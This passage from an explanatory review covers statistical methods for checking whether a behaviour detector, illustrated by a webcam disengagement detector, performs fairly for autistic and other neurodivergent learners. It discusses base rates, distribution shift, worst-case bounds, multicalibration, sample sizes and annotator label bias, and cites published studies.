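If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't also have the same sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). Base rates differ in the COMPAS data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The equation also applies to version 1 of the disengagement detector. To give both groups a positive predictive value of 80% while keeping sensitivity at 90%, the developers would need a specificity of 88% in group A and 58% in group B, which would replace the gap in predictive value with a 30-point gap in specificity.

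Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, found this conflict when they tested an algorithm that helps to diagnose autism in toddlers. By their criteria, positive predictive value was similar enough across most groupings, but sensitivity and specificity, tested together, differed too much in every grouping. They suggest that a likely reason is the high prevalence of autism in the sample, 80%. Another is that few children received a false positive. Only 41 of the 213 children in the validation sample did not have autism, and no girl was a false positive, so a few misclassified boys could produce a large gap in specificity.

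### Finding the cause of a gap

The remedy for a gap between groups depends on its cause. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models trained on three X-ray datasets wrongly reported "no finding" more often for patients from underserved groups, and concluded that the models underdiagnosed them. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the gap was not enough to establish this.

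In one of the datasets, for example, 7% to 9% of the women over 40 in three racial groups had the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of the younger women. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that, with a single threshold for everyone, such differences would contribute to the high false positive rate among young patients. Developers could correct for that. But if doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the labels themselves would be wrong, and the main remedy would be to relabel the images. The test labels would contain the same errors as the training labels, so a fair model could appear to have a gap and an unfair one might not. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

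Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to separate some of these causes. It divides the extra error in a target population into three parts:

extra error = more of the hard cases already seen in training + a changed relation between input and label + cases rare or absent in training

The relation between input and label can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict which population each case came from, and give the most weight to cases that could have come from either. If the model's error on these shared cases differs between the two populations, the relation between input and label has changed. The other two parts measure how each population differs from the shared cases.

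Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data in which they had created the shifts themselves. A model trained in West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between input and label. The researchers had created this change by withholding education level, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the loss of accuracy in the general population to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy there from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented but older people were included, giving more weight to the older people raised accuracy there from 69% to 80%.

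### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues adapted this idea to compare a group with the population it belongs to. The evaluator chooses a control variable *V*, which can be the inputs, the true states or the scores. Each person in the whole population then gets a weight proportional to P(*A* = *a* | *V*), the probability that someone with that value of *V* belongs to group *a*. This gives the weighted population the same distribution of *V* as the group. The test statistic is

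*T*ₐ = performance in group *a* − performance in the weighted population

If *T*ₐ is close to zero, the group does no worse than the population would with the same distribution of *V*, so the difference in *V* can explain the gap. The last column of the table of shifts refers to this kind of explanation. Matching on inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and matching on true states explains it under label shift. Matching on scores tests for sufficiency.

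In the example with three classes of learners, suppose the small group makes up 10% of all users. If the whole population is weighted to look away as much as the small group does, the detector's accuracy on it is also 74%, so *T*ₐ is zero. Then suppose that members of the small group often look away while listening, and that only 30% of those who look away some of the time are disengaged, instead of 60%. The detector's accuracy on the group falls to 56%. Its accuracy on the weighted population is 69.5%, so *T*ₐ is −13.5 percentage points, and the amount of looking away no longer explains the gap. *T*ₐ understates the difference because the population includes the group; accuracy on the majority alone, weighted in the same way, would still be 74%.

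Presentation shift would produce a gap that remains after matching on inputs and on true states. Outcome shift or a mixture of shifts could also produce such a gap, so the test rules out some explanations but can't show which of the remaining ones is correct.

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing under each shift. The results generally matched the table. For predictors without the group as an input, matching on inputs removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the inputs revealed the group. Matching on true states removed it only under label shift. Adding the group as an input improved prediction overall, except where matching on inputs had removed the gap. It did not reliably improve both sensitivity and specificity, since one often rose while the other fell.

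They also used California census records, divided into six groups by race and ethnicity, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap for income but generally not for insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved prediction for nearly all groups.

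### When the method excuses a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled evaluation can be misleading when the model fits the data poorly. Suppose the developers trained the disengagement detector on few people who look away some of the time. It flags none of these people, although 60% of them are disengaged, and accuracy in the small group drops from 74% to 62%. But the detector is equally inaccurate for everyone who looks away that much, so matching on inputs also gives 62% for the weighted population, and *T*ₐ is still zero. In the test, the whole gap appears to come from the group's behaviour, although 12 points of the error come from poor training.

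This limit matters especially for neurodivergent people, since developers rarely have much data on them. Matching on scores doesn't solve the problem. As Liu and colleagues point out, a predictor that gives every member of a group the group's average satisfies sufficiency perfectly, though it can't tell one member from another.

The census results may include an example of poor fit. The income scores violated sufficiency for the smallest group, which combined several Indigenous and Pacific Islander categories. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the group was too small a part of the data for the shared model to fit it well. Evaluators could use the same comparison to check *T*ₐ, but a separate model needs far more data than most studies of autistic people have, and even the smallest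 census group had 8,910 members.

The test has a different problem when a learner's behaviour almost identifies their group. If hardly any neurotypical learners looked away in the way autistic learners do, the weighted population would be almost entirely autistic. The test would then compare autistic learners with themselves and find no difference, whatever the cause of the errors.

Choosing a control variable also requires some knowledge of the subject matter. Pfohl et al. (2023) caution in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, that an unsuitable control variable can produce misleading results.

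### What selection bias does to the results

So far we have assumed that the sample represents the people on whom the school will use the detector. If it doesn't, both the table of results by group and the controlled evaluation may be wrong, and the data alone may not reveal the problem.

The effect of selection depends on what determines who gets into the sample. If only behaviour or group membership determines it, the best predictor that takes the group as an input still gives correct probabilities for the full population, but average results can change. Suppose a detector would pass 60 of 100 attentive autistic learners and flag the other 40 for looking away. If the software loses track of the eyes of 20 of those 40, and the evaluator drops their recordings, specificity appears to be 75% (60 out of 80) instead of 60%.

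Selection that depends on both the true state and the group is more harmful. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the state in each group, but only 50% of the people with it in one group and 25% in the other. If the true base rate were 50% in both groups, the base rates in the selected data would be 38% and 24%. Something similar could happen if disengaged learners tended to skip the quiz that supplies the labels, and autistic learners skipped it more often than others. A predictor trained on such data can satisfy sufficiency in the sample but violate it in the full population. To correct for this, the evaluator would need to know or assume how the selection worked.

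### The reply from defenders of reporting by group

Defenders can accept nearly all of this, because they treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as a conclusion. Barocas and colleagues had already warned that evaluators who ignore other factors can mistake a spurious correlation for a meaningful disparity. One of their examples is the 2019 NIST evaluation of face recognition, which found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST's report noted that the time between the two photographs of each person differed between the groups and might explain the result.

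Evaluators can sometimes design a study to rule out an explanation. Barocas and colleagues describe research on commercial speech recognition in which Black and white people spoke the same sequence of words. Word choice could not explain the higher error rates for Black speakers, so the fault probably lay in how the systems processed the sounds. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same approach when they repeated their comparison using only the South African portraits.

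Evidence also suggests that base rates don't explain every gap. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort their X-rays into 15 groups. Across the groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89. Neither measure depends directly on the base rate. But the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, which probably explains some of the most extreme figures.

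Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled evaluation in addition to reporting by group, so the two sides mostly agree about method. They can still disagree about what to do once an evaluator has explained a gap. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves fairness, but say that nobody should take this for granted. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a harsher penalty to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who did not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then proportional to the difference in their false positive rates.

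In the example with three classes of learners, the best possible detector wrongly flags 57% of attentive learners in the small group and 11% of those in the majority. Differences in how often these learners look away fully explain the gap. But if the school deducts a mark for each flag, attentive learners in the small group still lose, on average, about five times as many marks as those in the majority.

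## The view that a diagnosis is the wrong line to divide people by

All the methods described so far start from a list of who belongs to which group, which for neurodivergent people would normally be based on diagnosis. The objection is that a diagnosis groups together people who behave very differently. It also leaves out people who behave the same way but have no diagnosis or keep theirs private. Several newer methods look for where a detector fails without using named groups, but they need more data than most studies of neurodivergent people have.

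### What a diagnosis leaves out

Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga (2026), in *Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment*, point out that even the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, recognises that autism looks different depending on age, severity, and verbal and intellectual ability. The manual keeps autism as a category, but clinicians record separately whether the person also has an intellectual disability and how far their functional language is impaired.

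Dividing people by severity may not help much either. Huang and colleagues recorded 13 adults with IDD in conversation. The coded severity of intellectual disability was almost uncorrelated with how much each person spoke (−0.08), although 13 people are too few to rule out a real relationship.

Diagnoses also overlap. Apperly and colleagues cite an estimate that two in five autistic people also have ADHD, so these people belong in both rows of a table that reports results by diagnosis. A poor result for autistic learners might come mainly from those who have both conditions.

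Masking, which means hiding autistic traits, adds to the variation. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga note that it can make the traits less visible without the person being any better off. Suppose the disengagement detector on the teaching platform has a specificity of 90% for the half of attentive autistic learners who deliberately hold a steady gaze, and 60% for the half who look away while they listen. The table would show 75% for autistic learners, which would hide the failure on those who look away, just as an average over all learners can hide a failure on autistic learners.

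Evaluators often don't know whether someone has a diagnosis. Whether an adult has one depends partly on whether anyone ever referred them for assessment, and Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga count it as a failure when a system treats past labels or referral practice as an objective fact about a person. An autistic adult who was never assessed, or who chose not to tell the school, would be counted with everyone else.

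People with no recorded diagnosis would barely change the figure for "everyone else". In the earlier example of a 3% group with a specificity of 60%, if half of the group has no recorded diagnosis, that figure drops only from 90% to 89.5%. Specificity for the diagnosed half would still be 60% if the two halves behaved alike. But people who were diagnosed and agreed to say so may well behave differently from the rest of the group, and then their specificity would be a poor guide to theirs.

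### Hidden stratification

A labelled class can contain unrecognised subsets that a model handles differently. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this "hidden stratification" and measure its effects in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours in different parts of the lung.

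They looked for such subsets in three ways. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test data accordingly. In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. In *algorithmic measurement*, a program groups similar cases, and an expert examines the groups with high error rates.

Schema completion revealed that a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays was less sensitive to some types of fracture. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but a radiologist's labels for fracture type showed that its sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures and 90.0% for subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

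Error auditing uncovered a more dangerous problem in a model that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in 80% of the positive cases in the test set, and the model did much better when there was one:

| | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
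| Cases with a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cases without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was weakest on untreated patients, those without a drain, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. A table by age, sex or race might not have shown this, because having a drain is not a demographic attribute.

For the third approach, the researchers applied k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar cases, to the numbers that the network computes just before its final output. The clusters differed largely in whether cases had a chest drain, with drains in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The model had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained almost the same proportions of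 both.

All of this evidence comes from X-rays, not from tests of behaviour detectors. But the conditions in which the authors found hidden stratification included subsets that were rare, poorly labelled or hard to tell apart, and all three could plausibly apply to autistic learners who mask.

### Automatic search for weak slices

A slice is a subset of cases on which a model makes systematic errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the programs that search for slices automatically. Most of them use a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input. GEORGE clusters the embeddings within each class. Spotlight looks for dense regions where the error is high. Domino uses a separate model that represents images and text in the same space to group similar mistakes and describe each group.

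Konforti and colleagues object that such descriptions come from a model that had no part in the original decision, so they may be wrong about why the classifier failed. Their own method requires the classifier to be a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A disengagement detector of this kind might predict "eyes on the screen" and "taking notes" before predicting "disengaged".

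CB-SLICE changes each concept in turn to find the ones that most affect the wrong answers. It then clusters the errors by those concepts and reports which concepts define each cluster. On several benchmarks, it recovered known biases better than earlier methods. Recovering known biases is the usual test for slice search, but it can't show how many unknown biases a method would miss. Some slices reflected noise, so the researchers added a score that ranks slices by consistency.

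These programs do not need group labels, but they do need a record of which predictions were wrong, so a school would still have to find out who had been following the lesson. They also work only if the people who get wrong results look similar to each other in the data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering embeddings has a built-in weakness, because training leads a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to its task. If a disengagement detector has learned to use only gaze, its embeddings may not separate a learner who looks away to concentrate from one who looks away out of boredom.

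Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that clinicians may also be unable to tell what the cases in a discovered slice have in common. Their system, CAPRA, estimates recognisable attributes from the image itself, such as the patient's age band or the image quality, and corrects the estimates using a small set of images whose attributes are on record. The researchers combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 1 to 18 percentage points, but overall accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell in four.

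A school could use this approach to check whether its detector fails in poor lighting. Using it to guess who is autistic would be harder to defend, for the reasons Barocas and colleagues give against guessing group membership from appearance.

### Worst-case bounds

Instead of searching for particular slices, an evaluator can ask how badly the detector could perform on any group above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed a way to estimate this. The evaluator chooses a minimum share of the population, α, and a set of attributes, *Z*, that can define groups. The worst-case error is then

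*W*(α) = the highest average of E[error | *Z*] over any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the population

This equals the average error over the worst-off fraction α of the population, when people are ranked by the error expected for someone with their attributes. The evaluator trains a model on part of the data to predict the error from *Z*, then uses the rest to estimate the average over that fraction, correcting for the model's mistakes.

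In the earlier example with three classes of learners, the best possible detector was wrong about 40% of those who looked away some of the time and 5% of everyone else. If the small group makes up 10% of users, 24% of all users look away some of the time. When *Z* is the amount of looking away, the average error is 13.4%, the worst-case error for half of the users is 21.8%, and the worst-case error for any share up to 24% is 40%. The 40% bound therefore applies to the small group, and it can be calculated without knowing who belongs to that group. It is pessimistic, since the group's actual error is 26%.

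The same calculation can start from an acceptable error and find the share. If the school will accept an error of at most 20%, the smallest share for which the worst case is acceptable is 56%. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this share a certificate of robustness. A share this high would be a warning, because it gives no assurance about any minority.

The guarantee covers only groups that *Z* can define. Suppose again that members of the small group often look away while listening, and that the detector misclassifies 70% of the members who do so some of the time, who make up 6% of users. *Z* records only how much people look away, and the average error for everyone who does so some of the time is 47.5%. The bound for a 6% share is therefore 47.5%, far below the 70% error for these learners. The bound can understate the error caused by presentation shift unless *Z* includes something that distinguishes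 the people affected.

Li, Namkoong and Xia tested the method on records of 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors had found each patient's correct dose by trial and error. Four models that predict the dose had similar average errors, but in all four, the error for the worst-off 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

They also used the method to choose among four classifiers of satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. The best by the worst-case measure was based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. On images from 2016 to 2018, it was 38% accurate for Africa, the region with the worst results, while the other three were 31% to 33% accurate. If they had chosen by average loss on the older images, they would have picked one of those three.

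### Multicalibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the real frequencies, so that 70% of the learners with a score of 0.7 are disengaged. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires this in many overlapping groups at once. For every group *S* in a large collection, and every score *v*,

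| *v* − P(*Y* = 1 | person in *S*, score = *v*) | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. (The full definition allows exceptions for a small part of each group.) The collection might contain every group that a short decision tree can pick out from the data, such as "looks away often, takes notes and sits close to the camera". Nobody has to list the groups by name.

The algorithm starts with an existing predictor and searches the collection for a group and a range of scores where the predictions are too high or too low on average. It corrects those predictions and repeats the search until no large average error remains. For example, if learners who are taking notes and have a score of 0.7 are disengaged only 20% of the time, the algorithm lowers their score to 0.2. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the corrected predictor is no less accurate than the original, measured by squared error.

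Unlike sufficiency, multicalibration rules out giving every member of a group the group's average score, as long as the collection of groups being checked includes a subgroup that differs from that average. But the groups must be large enough, and a program must be able to identify them from the data. If two learners behave identically on camera and only one is listening, no correction based on the video can separate them.

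It also does not equalise sensitivity and specificity. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecaster who gives each day an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another, where both probabilities are correct. Dry days in the rainier city got worse forecasts than dry days in the other, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

Tests of multicalibration have had mixed results. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, 2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular data, images and text. On tabular data, simple neural networks were already so well calibrated within groups that the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration. The algorithms helped more with large image and language models. They were sensitive to their settings, worked best with a lot of data, and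 sometimes did little better than ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that some models had little error left to correct, though further correction generally reduced it.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, reported better results at Meta, where hundreds of models now use the method. Engineers give MCGrad a list of features, such as age and country, and it finds the miscalibrated regions itself. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the next-best method. When the researchers measured only groups they had specified for the competing methods but not for MCGrad, MCGrad still reduced the error by 54%, slightly more than the best competitor. It also outperformed Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method,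 on 24 of 27 models in live use.

Dataset size may explain part of the difference between these studies. On one of Tax and colleagues' two largest datasets, which had 3.2 million records, the error fell by 93%. It fell by only 4% and 3% on the two smallest, which had 30,000 and 11,079 records. The smallest had little miscalibration to begin with. Even the smallest dataset was far larger than any dataset on neurodivergent people described so far.

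### Comparing a person with their own past

A detector can also do without groups by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour. Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga put this at the centre of a framework they published in October 2026. They distinguish three operations that designers tend to confuse:

- *Population normalisation* measures how far a reading is from the average for a reference population.
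- *Subgroup calibration* checks whether a given score means the same thing in each group.
- *A personal baseline* measures how far a reading is from the same person's earlier readings.

They give an example of two people with the same reading, 0.50, which could be the share of a minute that each spent looking away. The population average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so both people are one standard deviation above average. But one person's own average is 0.44 and the other's is 0.52, and each person's readings have a standard deviation of 0.02. Measured against their own readings, the first person is three standard deviations above average and the second is one below.

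A new user has no history, so the framework begins with the population average and gradually replaces it. After *n* earlier observations, the baseline is

baseline = [*n* / (*n* + κ)] × own average + [κ / (*n* + κ)] × population average

where designers choose κ to set how quickly this happens. With κ = 10, a learner's own average counts for one-third after five lessons and two-thirds after 20. Until there is enough history, the system has to state that the baseline is not yet reliable. Designers can also restrict the comparison to similar situations, for instance to earlier lectures and not group work, but each situation then has fewer observations.

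With a personal baseline, the disengagement detector would handle one kind of presentation shift without anyone disclosing a diagnosis. A learner who always looks away for 25 seconds a minute would no longer cross a threshold set for other people. A personal baseline would not help someone who looks away more when concentrating, because the detector would flag them when they were listening hardest. It could also miss a learner who had been disengaged from the start, because the baseline records a person's usual behaviour, whether or not it is good for them.

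Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga present these ideas as hypotheses. They trained no system and report no trial. They say that personal baselines may add nothing to a population model, in which case designers should prefer the population model because it is simpler. They also warn that a personalised system is not necessarily fair, and they still want evaluators to check its errors by subgroup. A detector that used personal baselines would still need to be tested on people who mask and on people with both autism and ADHD.

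### What finer groups cost

Each new division of the sample leaves fewer people in every group. The number needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two groups have false-positive rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) in a test at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

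true negatives, which for this detector are attentive learners.

| False-positive rates | Attentive learners needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 30 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

A small sample is therefore enough to find a large failure. Small differences still matter when a false positive does serious harm. If a school uses a detector to accuse students of cheating, a false positive rate of 2% produces twice as many false accusations as a rate of 1%. At the World Health Organization's autism rate of 1 in 127, a random sample would need about 290,000 attentive learners to include 2,300 autistic ones, and about 730,000 to include 2,300 who were both autistic and had ADHD.

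Methods without named groups also need more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that estimating the result for the worst-off share α can require about 1/α times as much data as estimating an average with the same precision, or about 33 times as much for a share of 3%. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when the number of groups can grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, the data needed for multicalibration grow with 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data instead of four. With a small, fixed set of groups, it still takes about four times as much.

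#### Multiple comparisons

Testing many groups also produces false alarms about gaps in the detector's performance. Five yes-or-no attributes, such as autism, ADHD, intellectual disability, sex and being over 40, divide people into 32 groups. If the detector performed equally well on all of them and the evaluators ran 32 independent tests at the 5% level, they would have an 81% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap.

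The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Distinguishing 1% from 2% then takes about 4,700 attentive learners per group instead of 2,300. Slice search has the same problem in a less visible form, because a program that examines thousands of slices will find some that look bad by chance. Evaluators can guard against this by searching for slices in one half of the data and measuring their error in the other half.

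*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of medical prediction models, warned that dividing patients by combinations of attributes creates more groups with fewer patients in each. Even without such combinations, its estimates for patient groups were imprecise, and it may have lacked the statistical power to detect real differences.

#### Repeated samples from the same people

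The calculations above count each learner once. Studies of atypical populations more often collect many samples from a few people, and samples from one person resemble each other. If a detector misreads someone's gaze in one minute, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of samples per person and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same person. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

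The eye-contact dataset that Huang and colleagues collected has 2,962 samples from 13 people, or about 228 each. They did not report ρ, the correlation between samples from the same person. If it is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 227 × 0.1, or about 23.7, and the effective sample size is about 125. If a detector were right on 80% of the samples, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, but the real margin would be about 7.

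Recording the same people for longer would hardly help. With 13 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 13 / 0.1, or 130, however many hours of video there are. Recording 13 more people for the same time would double the effective sample size from 125 to 250.

#### Pooling groups by regression

Evaluators can reduce the cost by letting groups share information. Instead of estimating 32 separate false-positive rates, they fit a regression in which each attribute raises or lowers the odds of a false alarm:

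log odds of a false alarm = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × autism + *b*₂ × ADHD + … + *b*₅ × over 40

This regression estimates six numbers, and everyone with ADHD contributes to the estimate for ADHD, whatever other conditions they have. It can also include an adjustment for each person to account for repeated samples.

A multilevel regression also lets each of the 32 groups differ from the prediction, but only as far as its data justify. Roughly, it weights a group's own rate by *n* / (*n* + κ), as in the formula for personal baselines. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 6 of 10 attentive learners in a group for which the regression predicts 30%. With κ = 20, the group's own data count for one-third, so the estimate is 40%. If it had wrongly flagged 120 of 200, the estimate would be 57%.

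Pooling works poorly when a combination of attributes has an effect that the attributes don't have separately. Gender Shades found that Face++ had error rates of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 6.0% for lighter-skinned women. If the effects of sex and skin type simply added together, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 6%, but it was 34.5%. A multilevel regression with only a few darker-skinned women in the sample would have pulled its estimate for them towards the lower figure. The same could happen with autistic people who have ADHD, if a detector failed on them in a way that it didn't fail on people with only one of the conditions.

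## The view that the labels are wrong for the people being tested

Dividing learners into finer groups does not help if the test labels are wrong. All the measures described so far compare a detector's output with a label, and for many behaviour detectors that label is another person's opinion. If neurotypical annotators watched the webcam footage and marked anyone who looked away as disengaged, a detector could match every label and still misjudge autistic learners. Critics conclude that accuracy against such labels does not measure whether a detector is right about people whom the annotators misread.

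### An error that the annotators and the detector share

Suppose 1,000 autistic learners take a lesson and 200 of them stop following it. Annotators who judge by gaze correctly mark 180 of the 200 as disengaged, but they also mark 320 of the 800 attentive learners as disengaged because those 320 look away while they listen.

| | Annotated as disengaged | Annotated as attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
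| Really disengaged | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Really attentive | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A detector trained on labels like these reproduces the annotators' answer 95% of the time, whichever answer they gave and whatever the learner's true state. Against the labels, its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all 95%. But its real false positive rate depends on how the annotators treated attentive learners. They mislabelled 40% of them, so the detector wrongly flags

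0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 41%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 neurotypical learners, 200 are also disengaged. The annotators again miss 20 of the 200, but mislabel only 5% of the attentive learners.

| | Neurotypical learners | Autistic learners |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against the labels | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity against the labels | 95% | 95% |
| Real sensitivity | 86% | 86% |
| Real specificity | 90.5% | 59% |
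| Real positive predictive value | 69% | 34% |

An evaluator who had only the labels would report the first two rows and find no gap between the groups.

A detector that identified every learner's true state would agree with the annotators on 94% of the neurotypical learners but only 66% of the autistic ones. An evaluator who chose between models by worst-group accuracy would therefore reject it in favour of the one that copies the annotators. Controlled evaluation and multicalibration use the same labels, so they have the same weakness.

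Hiring more annotators reduces only the mistakes they don't share. If three annotators each mislabel 20% of cases independently, a majority vote is wrong in 10.4% of cases. If all three mislabel the same 20% because they follow the same rule about gaze, the vote is still wrong in 20% of cases, and their agreement makes the labels look reliable.

Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga describe a related mistake they call normative bias, which is treating a person's distance from the population average as enough evidence that something is wrong. They point out that developers can reduce differences in error rates between groups while still defining success as conformity to a neurotypical reference. They want developers to document where the labels came from and, where possible, how reliable they are.

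The claim that accuracy against such labels means nothing is too strong if someone has measured how often the annotators are wrong. Let *e* be the share of a group that the annotators mislabel, and *d* the share on which the detector disagrees with them. When *e* is larger than *d*,

*e* − *d* ≤ the detector's real error ≤ *e* + *d*

In the example, the annotators mislabel 34% of the autistic learners and the detector disagrees with them on 5%, so its real error must be between 29% and 39% (it is 35.6%). For the neurotypical learners, *e* is 6% and the real error is between 1% and 11%. An evaluator could estimate *e* and discover the gap by establishing the true state of even a modest sample from each group.

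### How well people read autistic faces

Psychology experiments give some idea of *e* for emotion. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (2015), Brewer, Biotti and colleagues asked autistic and neurotypical adults to pose happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, disgust and anger. Each person posed every emotion three times: simply on request, then so that the experimenter could guess the emotion, and finally while watching their own face on a camera display. The researchers took a still from each recording, giving 486 pictures of 15 autistic and 12 neurotypical people.

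Fourteen autistic and 13 neurotypical adults saw each picture for 0.8 seconds and chose one of the six emotions, without knowing whether the person in it was autistic. They were right about 54% of the neurotypical faces and 51% of the autistic ones, a statistically significant difference. Guessing would have given 17%. The gap looked largest for happiness, where neurotypical observers recognised 88% of the neurotypical faces posed simply on request and 67% of the autistic ones, but the study did not establish that the gap varied by emotion.

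Autistic observers also found autistic faces harder to read than neurotypical ones. Brewer and colleagues concluded that each autistic person's expressions are atypical in their own way, rather than part of an alternative set that autistic people share. The few autistic observers who saw pictures of themselves recognised 63% of their own expressions, compared with 50% of other autistic people's.

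This would make the problem hard to fix by recruiting autistic annotators. Asking the people in the recordings what they felt looks more promising, but Brewer and colleagues cite estimates that about half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, which means they have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. Discarding labels the observers were unsure of would not help much either, because they were about equally confident for both groups.

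The gap was only three percentage points, though, and observers misread nearly half of the faces in each group. A dataset labelled this way would have many wrong labels for both groups, and slightly more for autistic people. Brewer and colleagues expected a larger gap in real conversation, where people have less time to prepare an expression, but they did not test this.

More recently, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They mapped the movements onto a standard face to reduce the effect of differences in face shape. To show anger, autistic participants used the mouth more and the eyebrows less. Their smiles were less pronounced and did not reach the eyes, and they tended to raise the upper lip more to show sadness. These are average differences,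 and individual autistic people may vary widely. They are direct evidence of presentation shift, but only in posed expressions, which participants could produce without feeling the emotion.

### The double empathy problem

Central to the "double empathy problem" is the idea that neurotypical people misread autistic people, as well as the reverse. In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) described the problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". He argued that people who experience the world very differently have trouble understanding each other, and that both contribute to the failure. Psychologists had usually attributed failed communication to the autistic person's lack of empathy. Milton based his idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a limited amount of qualitative research.

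Researchers have predicted from it that non-autistic people should be worse at reading autistic people than at reading each other, and that autistic people should understand other autistic people better than non-autistic people do. Several experiments have tested these predictions using the filmed people's own reports as the right answers.

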